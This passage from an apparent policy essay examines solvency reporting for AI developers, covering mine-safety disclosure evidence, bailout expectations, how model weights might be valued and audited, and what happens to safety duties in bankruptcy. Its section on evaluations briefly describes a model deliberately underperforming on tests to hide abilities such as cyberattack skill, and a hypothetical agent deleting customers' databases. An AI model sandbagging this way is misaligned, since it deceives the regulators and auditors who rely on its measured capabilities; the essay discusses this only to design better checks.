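Exact figures can be just as unhelpful if the rule requires the wrong ones. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities on 31 March 2026. It also had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for computing, that do not count as debt. If a form had required only total debt, OpenAI could truthfully have reported zero and left these commitments out.

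### The mine-safety records

The best evidence that a compulsory safety report can do some good comes from mining. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Congress responded by requiring publicly listed mine owners to include safety violations, proposed fines and deaths in their annual and quarterly reports, and to file a notice within four business days when an inspector finds an imminent danger.

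The government was already posting these records on its website, usually within a day of an inspection. The rule therefore repeated public information in a more prominent place, which lets researchers measure the effect of the reporting alone. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, found that citations, injuries and productivity all fell. The detailed figures here come from an earlier version, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*.

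They compared mines owned by 151 companies that file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not file, using safety data from 2002 to 2013, before and after the rule. This method controls for lasting differences between mines and for changes that affected all mines in a given year.

| Outcome at mines covered by the rule | Change relative to other mines |
|---|---|
| Safety citations per hour of inspection | Down 11% |
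| Serious injuries per hour worked | Down 13% |
| Coal produced per hour worked | Down 7.1% |

Injuries fell by about one a year for every 500 full-time miners, counting only injuries that killed someone, disabled them permanently or kept them off work for at least a week. At a wage of $25 an hour, output of four tons an hour and a price of $50 a ton, labour costs are 12.5% of revenue, so a 7.1% fall in output per hour costs only about 0.9% of revenue.

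Minor citations fell too, whereas they should have risen if inspectors had gone easier on listed companies by recording serious violations as minor ones. Public anger after the explosion could also have made mines safer, but that would distort the comparison only if listed companies reacted more strongly than others, and Christensen and colleagues found no such difference after a 2006 disaster and the law that followed it. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80% and productivity by 11%. It put the lost productivity at 2.51 times the value of the added safety, so a fall in injuries does not by itself prove that a policy was worth its cost.

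Investors seem to have supplied some of the pressure. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% over the two days starting with an imminent-danger filing, and by 2.02% after a company's first one, though these estimates are rather uncertain. Mutual funds' holdings fell more than twice as much when a danger order appeared in a filing as when it appeared only on the government's website, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. The pressure did not work on every company. Alpha Natural Resources, the self-bonded coal company that later went bankrupt, made 35 of the 206 filings.

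An AI developer's report would lack the independent checks behind the mining companies' reports. Government inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and check it against written standards, whereas Northfell would count its own unfinished tests against its own safety claims. The study therefore supports making developers publish specific facts that an outsider has checked, but it gives little support for adding more pages of risk factors. A similar rule might also slow developers down, although people who want slower AI development would not see that as a harm.

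### What rivals, lenders and plaintiffs could use

According to A&O Shearman, SEC chairman Atkins argues that frivolous shareholder lawsuits drive capital away from public markets and raise insurance premiums for every listed company. More detailed reports would give plaintiffs more statements to challenge. If Northfell estimated a repair at $26 million and it cost $90 million, investors could claim the company had misled them.

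American law already reduces this risk by protecting many forecasts in a listed company's routine reports, provided the company adds meaningful cautions. The protection does not cover forecasts in an initial public offering or in the financial statements. It also applies only to lawsuits by investors, so an injured customer could still use Northfell's debt card in court.

Published stop conditions create a different problem, because other people can plan around them. Northfell's bank would know that the board had 30 days to find money before it began to close the company, and could hold out for a higher interest rate until just before the deadline. A rival could offer Northfell's customers a discount that same month. Attackers might set off confusing alarms, knowing that staff must pause an agent if they cannot explain an alarm within 30 minutes.

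Developers don't seem to find all of this equally worrying. OpenAI published its 30-minute rule voluntarily, so it presumably thought the benefits of doing so outweighed any help it gave attackers. The cash trigger is more sensitive, since a lender who knows it can profit immediately and without technical skill.

### A disclosure rule that never took effect

Even a well-designed rule may not last. In March 2024 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report material risks from climate change, and larger ones to report their greenhouse gas emissions if these were material. Business groups and Republican-led states sued, and the SEC put the rule on hold in April while the case went ahead.

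Donald Trump then won the presidency, and in March 2025 the SEC voted to stop defending its rule, but did not repeal it. Deloitte's *SEC Releases Status Report on Final Rule on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2025) reports that in July the SEC told the court it had no plans to reconsider the rule and asked for a decision. In September the court declined to decide the matter for the SEC and suspended the case until the agency either reconsidered the rule or defended it.

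The SEC proposed to rescind the rule in May 2026 and received more than 19,000 comments, most of them form letters. Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026) reports that the agency was still reviewing them on 31 August. The SEC does not appear to have made a final decision since. The rule was adopted more than two and a half years ago and has not been rescinded, but no company has ever had to follow it.

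A solvency rule for AI developers could easily meet the same fate if the SEC adopted it without Congress. The mine-safety requirement has lasted since 2010, partly because Congress wrote it into a statute that the SEC cannot repeal. A statute offers only partial protection, though. The same 2010 law required companies to report on minerals from the Congo region, and a court struck down part of that requirement as compelled speech.

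California's climate laws show where that line may fall. On 9 November 2026 a federal appeals court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, as Simpson Thacher (2026) explains. The court temporarily blocked a requirement to report suppliers' and customers' emissions, along with a separate law requiring companies to describe their financial risks from climate change. By analogy, a requirement that Northfell report the number of its unfinished tests might survive a legal challenge more easily than a requirement that it describe the chance of catastrophe.

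Political reversals can also help disclosure. A&O Shearman doubts that Atkins's deregulation will last beyond the current administration. But because the rules could change in either direction, a developer might reasonably wait to build a reporting system.

### Whether lenders would expect a rescue

If the government examined a developer's solvency every year, lenders might conclude that it would not let the developer fail. They would then lend more cheaply and ask fewer questions, and the developer could take bigger risks.

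In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of a government "backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", and said it could lower the cost of borrowing and let a company borrow more against its assets, according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025). Suppose lenders would advance 60% of the value of Northfell's $16 billion of chips and data centres at 8.5% interest, but 80% at 5% with a federal guarantee. With the guarantee, Northfell could borrow $12.8 billion instead of $9.6 billion, and its yearly interest would still fall from $816 million to $640 million.

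AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) reported that the remark caused an uproar and that Friar soon withdrew it. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and pointed out that America had at least five major developers. "If one fails, others will take its place," he wrote in a post quoted by The Edge Singapore.

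In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren noted that OpenAI had asked the administration in October to expand a chip-making tax credit to cover data centres and to use the Defense Production Act for grants or loan guarantees. Warren suspected that OpenAI was deliberately tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that the state would have to intervene.

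A year later, people on both the left and the right still expected a bailout or were trying to prevent one. Progressive House Democrats drafted a resolution against bailouts, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. On the right, Horowitz warned of a bailout in 2027 and noted that Trump had floated a federal stake in Nvidia (*The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*).

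All of this happened without mandatory solvency reports, so they can't be the main source of the expectation. Lenders care more about how much damage a failure would do. Silicon Valley Bank was not on regulators' list of systemically important banks, and the government guaranteed all its deposits anyway. A solvency regime would add much more to the expectation if the regulator could also lend to developers or guarantee their debts.

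Lenders don't seem to be counting on a federal rescue at present, since they are demanding far higher yields than they would if they were confident of one. Anthropic's junior debt yields about 8.5%. Horowitz reports that some bonds of CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out AI computing, yield almost 18%, and that insuring $10 million of its debt against default costs about $1.3 million a year.

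Support can also take forms that bond prices would not clearly show. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's term "covert bailout" for help such as looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competition. They apply it to a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026. A solvency report could reveal some of this support by listing every public loan, guarantee and tax credit the developer receives. Taxpayers would then know how much they already had at stake before anyone asked them for more.

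### Developers inside Google and Meta

The sceptics are right about the solvency figures for Alphabet and Meta. Both could pay almost any plausible bill, so a report on their solvency would not reveal whether their AI units had finished their safety tests. A rich parent company can cut the budget for guarding old model weights, or close a research team, without coming near insolvency.

They are less clearly right about the rest of the report. Only a third of the 151 companies in the mine-safety study worked mainly in mining. Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate with a large insurance business, had to publish safety records because one of its energy companies owned a utility that owned several mines. Congress had made the mine the unit of reporting, so the parent's size did not hide the record. A rule for AI could similarly require companies to report on each model and on whether the parent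 has legally guaranteed the AI unit's debts and safety duties.

However, investors in a large corporate group may not react much to what it discloses. Christensen and colleagues found that share prices generally responded more strongly to danger notices from mining companies than from companies in other industries. A missing safeguard at Google DeepMind would have to be very serious to move Alphabet's share price, so the pressure would have to come from customers, staff or regulators instead.

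### What confidential reports would solve

Developers could send their reports to a regulator in confidence, as California's AI law already allows for some risk assessments. Northfell could then admit its $2 billion shortage without alarming customers or telling its bank the deadline for closing the company. Rivals would learn nothing useful. Plaintiffs still could, unless the law also kept the reports out of court and exempted them from public-records requests.

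Confidential information about a company's solvency can become public when the company is most vulnerable. In September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers queued outside its branches the next day, and the run stopped only after the government guaranteed their deposits. Even if a listed developer reported to the regulator privately, the ordinary rules would still require it to publish any going-concern doubt.

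Confidential reports would not weaken the expectation of a rescue and might strengthen it, since lenders could assume that the regulator knew of a problem and would deal with it. They also would not make Alphabet's solvency more informative. They would somewhat reduce boilerplate, because a regulator can reject a vague answer and ask for a number.

But a regulator that has the facts may not act on them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, and its customers knew about none of them. The mine-safety regulator already had every citation before 2010, and injuries fell further once companies had to publish the same records for investors. The case for confidentiality is therefore much stronger for Northfell's cash trigger and its talks with the bank than for its list of unfinished safety tests.

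## Whether model weights can be valued and verified

Northfell's balance sheet lists $18 billion of assets, made up of cash, money customers owe it, chips and buildings. It leaves out the model those customers pay for. The same gap is much larger at Anthropic, which investors valued at about $2 trillion when it listed, when it had about $250 billion in cash and investments. Most of the remaining $1.75 trillion is the value investors placed on things its balance sheet leaves out, such as the weights of its current models, the knowledge of its staff, and models it hasn't trained yet.

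A solvency report could omit the value of model weights, as developers' accounts do, or include a figure for it. Including a figure would help a developer that looks insolvent only because its accounts omit its most valuable asset. But unless outsiders could check the figure, a failing developer could easily use it to look solvent.

### Why training costs rarely become an asset

Northfell capitalises the cost of the chips it buys, recording an asset and writing it off over the years of use. If it spends the same sum on computing to train a model, it usually records an expense, which leaves no asset on the balance sheet.

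American accounting rules have no special treatment for AI. KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026) explains that a company first determines which of the ordinary software rules applies, based on how people will use the model.

| Use of the model | American rule | When the company can capitalise costs |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the company's own research and development | ASC 730-10 | Generally never |
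| By customers over the internet, or by the company's own staff | ASC 350-40, internal-use software | After the preliminary stage, once managers have committed the money and will probably finish and use the software |
| By customers who receive a copy | ASC 985-20, software for sale | After the company has shown that the product is technically feasible, and until its release |

Most frontier models seem to count as internal-use software, because customers use them through a website or an app and never receive the weights. Northfell could therefore, in principle, capitalise part of the cost of a training run. But it would have to know early that the model would work, and researchers often learn this only near the end. It could also capitalise only direct costs, and KPMG gives rented computing that isn't dedicated to one project as an example of an indirect cost. Because Anthropic runs its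 machines as one shared pool, much of its training cost would probably be indirect and remain an expense.

Good usage records might let a developer capitalise some of its training costs. Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development*, which covers AI coding tools rather than model training, explains that usage records can tie a charge to a project when the company pays for each unit it consumes. If the company owes a fixed sum regardless of use, dividing that sum among projects only spreads an overhead. By the same reasoning, a developer would struggle to capitalise training done under contracts with a minimum spend.

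In September 2025 FASB amended the internal-use rule for financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, though companies may adopt the change earlier. The amendment drops the project stages. A company will start to capitalise costs once managers have authorised and committed the funding and the company will probably finish the software and use it as intended. It can't treat completion as probable while the development is still significantly uncertain, for example because the software has novel functions that coding and testing have not yet proved. Customers pay for a new frontier model because it can do things that earlier ones could not. A developer will therefore have spent most of the money before it resolves the uncertainty, so the amendment will probably put few weights on balance sheets.

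A developer can sometimes record training data as an asset but not the model trained on it. Suppose Northfell pays $300 million for a three-year licence to a news archive that it will use for several models. Under the rules KPMG describes, the licence is an asset because it is a contractual right with more than one use, and Northfell might write off $100 million a year. If Northfell also spent $2 billion on computing to train a model on the archive, its balance sheet after a year could list the licence at $200 million and omit the model.

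The international standard, IAS 38, requires a company to expense research costs but to capitalise development costs if it can show that the product is technically feasible, that it intends to finish the product and can use or sell it, and that the product will bring in money. The company must also have the resources to finish the product and be able to measure the development costs.

These conditions look more generous than the American ones, but MiniMax, a Chinese developer that has since listed in Hong Kong, reports under international standards and still treats training, fine-tuning and experiments as expenses. In the first nine months of 2025 it spent $2.67 on cloud computing to train models for every dollar of revenue, down from $5.30 a year earlier.

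MiniMax's liabilities exceeded its assets by $1.3 billion on 30 September 2025, according to the *Accountant's Report* in its draft listing document. The main cause was $2.3 billion of preferred shares, which counted as debt until the listing converted them, much like Anthropic's notes. Without those shares, MiniMax's assets would have exceeded its liabilities by about $1 billion. The directors still considered the company a going concern because they expected the conversion and had a cash forecast covering at least the next twelve months. They didn't rely on any value for the models.

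Both sets of rules treat a model differently once it is acquired. If another company took over Northfell, the buyer would have to estimate the model's fair value and record it as an asset. The recorded value of the weights would rise from zero to perhaps several billion dollars in a day, although the file was the same. Valuers already estimate the value of software and drug research in takeovers, so the lack of a recorded value before a takeover does not show that weights are impossible to value.

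### What the international standard-setters are considering

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes IAS 38, is reviewing what should count as an intangible asset. Its first two test cases are cloud computing and agile software development, in which programmers release and revise a product continuously. The IASB's *Other potential test cases* (2026), a staff paper for its January meeting, considered whether to add data and AI.

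The staff advised against it. Accountants and companies had told them that developers of AI applications usually expense the cost, because they cannot show until late in the project that the product works and will make money. It is also hard to say whether the asset is the application, its training data or both, when it is ready for use, and how long it will last. The staff thought that most of these problems resembled those of agile software and could serve as examples within that case. Some of the board's advisers, mainly from Asia and Oceania, disagreed, because a system that keeps learning has no obvious completion date. One adviser suggested that an AI system might gain value with age. The staff did not ask the board for a decision.

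A few companies also asked whether IAS 38's ban on capitalising money spent on "training activities" applies to training an AI application. The staff left that question to a later part of the project.

Investors and analysts wanted companies to disclose what they spend on AI, how they fund it, how much control they have over these assets, and how they estimate useful lives. They generally did not ask for more of the assets to be put on the balance sheet, and some accepted that part of the information is commercially sensitive. A solvency report could likewise publish the inputs to a valuation, even if the solvency test excluded the total.

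China has already tried encouraging companies to record a similar asset, data. Since January 2024, its finance ministry's guidance has explained how to capitalise data under existing standards. The IASB staff cite studies that found about 100 of some 5,400 listed companies did so in 2024, with data averaging 1% to 2% of their total assets. About a quarter of the companies that recorded data as an intangible asset later changed the amount, which is a high rate of revision for a figure that lenders might rely on.

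### Valuing a model by cost or by comparison

The cost method values a model at what the developer spent on it or what it would cost to replace. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The filing does not divide this among models, and any division would be partly arbitrary because one experiment may help several of them.

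Suppose a developer spent $2 billion on a model's final training run, after spending $3 billion on experiments and failed runs. With better chips and methods, a rival could now build an equal model for $1.2 billion. The developer could defend valuing the model at $5 billion (total spending), $2 billion (the final run) or $1.2 billion (replacement cost). Replacement cost is the most useful figure to a creditor, since a buyer would not pay $5 billion for something it could make for $1.2 billion unless it was in a hurry. But none of the figures shows whether anyone wants the model, because training a useless model costs as much as training a good one.

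The market method values an asset from the prices of similar assets, but there is almost no market in frontier weights. Licence fees are a partial guide. MiniMax, for example, charges a fixed fee to customers who run its models on their own systems. These customers get a copy but no right to stop others from using the model, so the price of exclusive ownership could be far higher. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download. A model no better than a free one would sell for close to nothing, however much it cost to train.

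### Valuing a model by its income

The income method adds up what the model will earn, with less weight on money that is distant or doubtful. A simple version is:

value = M / (r + d + h)

M is the model's current yearly margin after the costs of serving and selling it. The discount rate, r, reflects how much less investors value money they receive later. The rate of obsolescence, d, is how fast the margin shrinks as better models appear. The hazard, h, is the yearly rate of events that would end the income, such as a theft or the release of an equally good free model.

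The formula M/(d + r + h) adds up the model's expected discounted margin over all future years. After shrinking at a steady rate d for t years, the annual margin is M × e^(−dt). Discounting multiplies this by e^(−rt), and the chance that no theft or free rival has yet ended the income multiplies it by e^(−ht). If the margin halves every T years, d is 0.693/T.

In a hypothetical case, the model earns $10 billion a year with a half-life of nine months, and the discount rate is 12%. Then d is 0.924, and the value is $10 billion divided by 1.044, or about $9.6 billion.

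| Half-life of the margin | Yearly hazard | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No obsolescence | None | $83.3 billion |
| 18 months | None | $17.2 billion |
| 18 months | 20% | $12.8 billion |
| 9 months | None | $9.6 billion |
| 9 months | 20% | $8.0 billion |

Obsolescence affects a model's value far more than the other inputs do. A model with a nine-month half-life is worth slightly less than one year of income at its present rate. Raising the discount rate from 12% to 20% would lower its value only from $9.6 billion to $8.9 billion. The hazard of theft also has a modest effect, because a model stolen after two years has already lost most of its value. If a theft would cost the owner only half the margin, the right hazard is 10% instead of 20%, and the value is $8.7 billion.

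A model's income value can exceed any price a buyer would pay. Suppose a rival could build an equal model in six months for $1.2 billion. Buying the existing one would save the rival that money and give it six months of income, which is worth about $3.9 billion today. The rival would therefore pay at most about $5.1 billion for a model whose income is worth $9.6 billion.

### How fast models lose value

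PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months. With the invented inputs and no hazard, that half-life gives a value between $6.6 billion and $12.3 billion. PitchBook presents the half-life as an analyst's judgement, not a measurement, and a model's income may not fall at the same rate as its benchmark lead.

Anthropic's prices allow a rough check. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says that Opus 5.5, released in September, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads. In the first half of the year, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If Opus 5 had to match its successor's price, a task that sold for $1 would sell for 60 cents and still cost 15 cents to serve. The margin would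 fall from 85 cents to 45 cents, or by 47%, so one new release could reduce it almost as much as a full half-life would.

The same calculation for Fable 5 gives a fall from 85 cents to 60, or 29%. Fable 5 was among Anthropic's newest models in mid-June, and its successor was on sale by the end of October. A 29% fall in less than five months implies a half-life of under ten months. This estimate assumes that customers care only about price and that serving costs stayed the same. It also leaves out any income lost to rivals' new models. Still, it suggests that the nine-month figure is reasonable and that 18 months is probably too high.

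A developer's total income lasts much longer than the income from any one model's weights. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals', yet revenue still rose by almost half that quarter. PitchBook argues that customers' switching costs do not decay as benchmark leads do, because companies have built Claude into their programming and compliance systems. When such a customer moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, Anthropic keeps the income, but a creditor with a claim only on the Opus 5 weights would lose it.

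This difference explains why a share price is a poor guide to the value of weights. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. According to Tom's Hardware, 66% of first-half revenue was left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. If that share still held, the yearly margin would be about $45 billion. At a 12% discount rate and no hazard, all its current models together would be worth about $43 billion with a nine-month half-life, or $77 billion with an 18-month one. That is 2% to 4% of the company's value at listing. Investors must have paid mostly for the expectation that Anthropic will keep producing better models and keep its customers, and a company in financial trouble might be unable to do either.

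There is much less evidence about the hazard. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that hackers, state-sponsored groups and insiders, including people hired under false identities, might gain access to the company's models. These warnings are not enough to estimate a yearly rate. A rival can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without the file, by training on the model's answers. This copying is probably gradual, so it fits better in the rate of obsolescence than in the hazard.

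### What an outsider could check

The developer would supply most of these inputs, and it has an interest in the result. An auditor can confirm some of the underlying facts much more easily than others.

An auditor can easily confirm that a file exists and has not changed by using a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash completely. Northfell could publish the hash of its model on 31 December without revealing the weights, because nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. If an auditor recalculated the hash in June and got the same result, the file would be the one Northfell had in December. Reading a ten-terabyte file at one gigabyte a second would take under three hours. But a file of random numbers also has a hash, so the auditor must also load the weights and check that the model answers questions.

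The auditor must then confirm that this is the model customers are paying for. The auditor can put the same questions to the file and, through an ordinary customer account, to the public service. If both use the same settings, the answers should be very similar, but they may not be identical because different chips round numbers differently and Northfell may serve a compressed version or filter its answers. A developer could use those expected differences to hide a cheaper substitute. Secure hardware offers stronger evidence. Some chips can use a secret key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement of which software they are running, and engineers can extend the statement to cover the weights. The auditor must still trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key.

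Invoices show how much a developer spent on computing in total, but not how much of it went to one model. Proof of training is meant to establish that share. During training, the developer saves regular snapshots of the weights, along with the order of the data and the random settings. The auditor picks some stretches of training at random, reruns them, and checks that each snapshot leads to the next.

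Suppose Northfell divided a $2 billion training run into 1,000 segments and the auditor reran 20 of them, at a cost of about $40 million. The auditor would have an 88% chance of catching at least one fake if Northfell had faked 10% of the segments, but only an 18% chance if it had faked 1%. Chips do not repeat long calculations exactly, so the auditor has to accept near matches, and researchers have exploited that tolerance to forge early versions of these records. Even a perfect record covers only the run that the developer chose to submit, so it leaves out failed experiments, and it doesn't show that the result was worth $2 billion.

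Evaluations measure what a model can do, which is closer to what a buyer would pay for. A developer that wants a high valuation can train its model on published test questions, so the auditor needs questions that nobody at the company has seen. A model that scores below its true ability is harder to deal with. The developer may have trained it to hold back, or the model may recognise the test and do worse on purpose. An auditor with access to the weights can briefly train a copy on similar tasks. If the copy's score rises from 40% to 75% after a few hundred examples, the original model probably had most of the ability already. If the score stays low, the ability may be absent or the training may have failed to bring it out.

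A score that is too low does a creditor little harm, since it leads to a cautious valuation. For a safety regulator the same error is dangerous, because a model that hides its skill at cyberattacks might not get the safeguards it needs. Developers would want high scores when borrowing and low scores when trying to avoid safety duties. Using the same evaluations for both purposes would therefore discourage both kinds of cheating, at least for skills that are both profitable and dangerous, such as programming.

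No method can show that there are no other copies of a model's weights. Northfell could keep its weights encrypted, let only secure chips decrypt them, and log each use. It could also cap the data leaving its network. With a cap of 50 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to send out a ten-terabyte file, or less if the file were compressed. These controls make future theft harder, but they can't detect a copy that an employee made before they were in place, and a log can miss an attack that bypasses the system. An auditor can report that the controls work and that there is no sign of theft, but not that Northfell has the only copy.

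### Models that nobody outside has seen

An unreleased model is harder to check because outsiders can't compare it with a public service and may not know it exists. An auditor could look for one by accounting for all the developer's computing. If Northfell used 30% of its computing to serve customers and 50% on declared projects, and left 5% idle, the auditor would ask about the remaining 15%. Northfell could also give a regulator a hash of each finished model. The hashes would reveal nothing about the models now, but Northfell could use them in a later dispute to prove which models it had on a given date.

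An unreleased model's value depends on whether the developer can release it. Suppose a model would earn $20 billion a year if it went on sale today, with that income halving every nine months. At a 12% discount rate and with no hazard, it would be worth about $19.2 billion. If its safeguards instead need six more months of work and have a 60% chance of succeeding, and the developer will shelve the model if they fail, the value falls to about $6.8 billion, because rivals catch up during the delay and the model may never be released.

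If a solvency test counted that model, deciding to do the safety work would remove $12.4 billion from the developer's assets. A developer close to the limit could become insolvent on paper by delaying a dangerous release, which would give its managers a strong reason not to delay. This is the best argument against counting unreleased models at any positive value. The report should still list them, since a thief could do at least as much damage with an unreleased model as with one on sale.

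### Why lenders prefer chips

Lenders have advanced tens of billions of dollars against the chips that Anthropic leases, and Broadcom has guaranteed much of the debt. No loan of that size is publicly known to be secured mainly on a frontier model's weights.

Chips can earn money for almost anyone who can install and run them. The Innovation Attorney, in *SpaceX's IPO*, argues that SpaceX's contract to rent computing clusters to Anthropic confirms that the hardware has commercial value regardless of Grok's quality. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates that the original rent of $1.25 billion a month would repay SpaceX in under a month, based on an early draft that put the construction cost at $2.7 million per megawatt. That cost is so low that it probably leaves out the chips, so the true payback period must be much longer. Even so, a lender that took over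 the clusters could keep collecting rent if customers abandoned Grok.

A lender can also repossess a chip from a borrower that defaults. A lender that repossesses weights gets a copy, but the borrower, a former employee or a thief may still have another. American law lets a lender register a claim over intangible property, probably including weights. This protects the lender against other creditors but doesn't stop anyone from running a stolen copy abroad. Much of the legal protection for weights probably depends on keeping them secret, so one leak could end that protection.

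The difference grows during the time a lender needs to establish a default and sell the collateral. Suppose this takes a year. Chips whose resale value halves every three years would keep 79% of it, while a model whose value halves every nine months would keep 40%. The lender could therefore lend about twice as much against each dollar of chips, even before allowing for the risk that the weights are stolen. A buyer of the weights would also need computing capacity, engineers who understand the model, and in some cases the government's permission to receive it.

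A lender can count chips, test them and find out what similar ones sold for last month. Chips are still far from perfect collateral, because Google's are harder to lease out again than Nvidia's, and a collapse in demand for AI would reduce the value of all of them.

### How much a solvency test should count

A company's accounts don't settle whether its model weights count toward solvency. American bankruptcy law compares a company's debts with its property "at a fair valuation", so a court could count weights that the balance sheet omits. Regulators writing a reporting rule would have to decide how to treat them.

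In a forced sale, Northfell's chips, cash and other recorded assets would raise $8 billion, but it owes $11 billion. Suppose its model cost $4 billion to develop and earns a margin of $4 billion a year, which Northfell spends on research and other bills. If Northfell failed, many customers would leave, and a buyer might earn only $1.5 billion a year. The sale would take six months, and the buyer would assume a 20% yearly hazard. The half-life is nine months and the discount rate 12%, as before.

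| Treatment of the weights | Value | Northfell's assets minus its debts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | −$3.0 billion |
| Cost of development | $4.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Income if Northfell survives | $3.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Income to a buyer after Northfell fails | $0.6 billion | −$2.4 billion |

Northfell passes the solvency test only if the test values its model at what it spent or assumes that the company will survive. Cost is the worst basis, because a developer could improve its apparent solvency by wasting money on a larger training run. Income under current ownership belongs in a going-concern forecast, which already includes the model's future sales as cash receipts, so also adding the model as an asset would count the same money twice.

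That leaves zero and the discounted value to a buyer. The discounted value is more accurate on average, since working weights are rarely worthless, and always using zero would penalize a young developer whose model was nearly its only asset. But the discounted value depends on a half-life and a hazard that nobody can measure well, and on exclusivity that nobody can verify. Doubling the buyer's margin to $3 billion would double the value, and no auditor could easily prove the higher margin wrong. Undervaluing the weights may make a sound developer raise more capital than it needs, while overvaluing them could let a failing developer keep borrowing until it had no money left to guard its models.

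It is therefore better to start both tests of solvency by valuing the weights at zero. In the cash-flow test, Northfell can't use its model to repay the loan due in March unless a sale or a new loan closes before then. In the balance-sheet test, the developer should publish the weights' discounted value and its inputs beside the result, so that readers can substitute their own half-life. Leaving the weights out would rarely change the outcome for a large developer with as much cash as Anthropic.

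The rule could allow an exception when an independent party has put money at risk. If a bank signed an agreement to lend Northfell $500 million against the weights alone, with no guarantee from an investor or supplier, the test could count that $500 million, which would still leave Northfell $2.5 billion short. The bank would have had good reason to check the file, the half-life and the security around it before signing.

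## Whether safety duties survive a developer's insolvency

If Northfell fails, its lenders will want to sell the weights and regulators will want someone to keep guarding them. Congress wrote American bankruptcy law to preserve a failing company's property and share it among creditors, and the law has no provisions specific to AI models. Statutory duties generally continue while the company operates, but its published promises seldom bind whoever buys its assets.

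Suppose Northfell's bank extends the March loan to September in return for a claim on almost everything the company owns, including the weights. In August, Northfell's agent deletes customers' databases, which costs them $400 million. Other customers leave, and in September the company files for bankruptcy.

### The first weeks after filing

Northfell files under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which normally leaves managers in charge while they reorganise or sell the business. Under Chapter 7, a trustee would replace them, usually close the business, and sell what remained. In either case, almost everything Northfell owns becomes part of the bankruptcy estate, the pool of property used to pay its creditors. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that it can be hard to tell what an AI company's estate contains, because the company's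 models may depend on code, data and services that belong to others.

Filing also triggers an automatic stay, which stops creditors from suing Northfell or seizing its property. The bank can't take the weights, and a data-centre owner that holds a copy can't sell or delete it over unpaid rent, but the stay doesn't protect the weights from theft.

Despite the stay, regulators can still enforce laws that protect public safety, though they can't collect a fine for past conduct. Another federal law, section 959(b) of Title 28, requires the managers of a bankrupt company to operate its property in line with state law. Northfell must therefore keep reporting incidents, and it must keep monitoring its agent if a statute requires it to follow its own safety framework. No statute enforces the same promise made only in a blog post, and Northfell can drop its plan to spend $300 million on safety research.

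The duty to report incidents may not cover theft of a model's weights. According to Counsel Stack's copy of California's law on frontier AI, unauthorised access to weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a departing engineer copied Northfell's model, the company might not have to report the theft under that law until it led to a death or injury.

Because the bank has a claim on Northfell's cash, the company can spend it only with the bank's consent or the court's permission, normally under a detailed budget. The bank expects full repayment from the sale of the chips, so it has little reason to pay for monitoring.

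An insolvent developer may find it harder to keep staff than cash. Character.AI, a chatbot company much smaller than any frontier developer, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that 66 of its 86 employees had gone to Disney, which is expected to pay them $180 million over three years. That is nine times what Disney offered for a licence to the company's technology. PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026) reports that Disney agreed to provide services from some of those people so that Character.AI could "safely operate" its platform for a limited time. Northfell might want to pay its head of preparedness, Helen Brandt, a bonus to stay, but the Bankruptcy Code tightly restricts such bonuses for senior managers. Among other things, Northfell would have to show that she had a genuine job offer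 elsewhere at the same pay or more.

Some companies fail too fast for an orderly Chapter 11. Builder.ai, a London start-up that sold AI-assisted app development, collapsed in May 2025 after a lender took $37 million from its accounts, leaving about $5 million. Engineer.ai Corp., the company behind the brand, entered Chapter 7 in Delaware on 2 June. Morgan Lewis notes that the case centred on alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about AI, so it settled little about how courts should treat models. If Northfell's bank had emptied its accounts before the company filed, a trustee might have found the monitoring switched off and nobody left who knew which servers held the weights.

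### Selling the weights free of old claims

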